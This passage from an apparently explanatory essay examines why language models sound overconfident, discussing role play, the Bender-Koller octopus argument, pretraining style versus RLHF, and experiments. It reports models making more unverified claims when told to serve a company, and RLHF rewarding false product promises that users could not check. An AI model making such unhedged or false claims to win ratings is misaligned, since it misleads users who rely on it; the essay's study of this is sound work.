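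If this is right, "trained to perform confidence" can be a fair description of the character that training makes most likely. This view also explains why a prompt can change the character. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims increased by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further training. But calling the behaviour role play doesn't explain where it came from. The character could sound sure because raters liked confident answers or because the training text is full of people who sound sure.

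A more radical reply is that a program makes no assertions, so it can't be overconfident. Reynolds recounts a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages between two stranded people. Bender and Koller argue that because the octopus has never seen the things these people discuss, its replies have no connection to those things. Some philosophers disagree, including some who hold that words keep their meaning through their history of human use.

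DeVilling avoids this dispute by judging a model's output on how it functions for the reader. The answer "It's Dar es Salaam" can mislead someone who takes it as information, whether or not the program asserted anything. Displayed confidence can therefore be measured without resolving the dispute, but words like "liar" and "insincere" depend on its outcome because they imply a speaker who knows better.

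### The style of the training text

Models may also make unhedged statements because they learn to imitate text such as encyclopedias and textbooks, which rarely contain phrases like "I think". If that were the whole explanation, post-training would have failed to teach models to express doubt, which is different from selecting for confidence.

In Zhou's comparison of GPT-3 versions, certainty words outnumbered hedges only after RLHF, which suggests that pretraining isn't the whole explanation. But the comparison leaves out plain statements, which contain neither and are the style most in question here. A better test would be to ask every checkpoint of an open model the same questions and count plain, emphatic and hedged answers separately. If the base model already gives plain answers to 90% of the questions, later training can account for only a small part of the plain style.

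### The problem with "rather than"

Training can select for confidence and competence at once, just as a toy could let through only balls that are both small and light. The phrase "confident rather than competent" wrongly implies that training has to choose between them. The invented reward scores above would select for both wherever the model can answer correctly.

The two did conflict in the shop experiment. Users couldn't check the features and rated the assistant before using the product, so a false promise could be rated as highly as a true one. *RLHS* (2025), by some of the same researchers, showed evaluators a simulated outcome before they gave their rating. Users made better choices than with ordinary RLHF, and their satisfaction stayed high.
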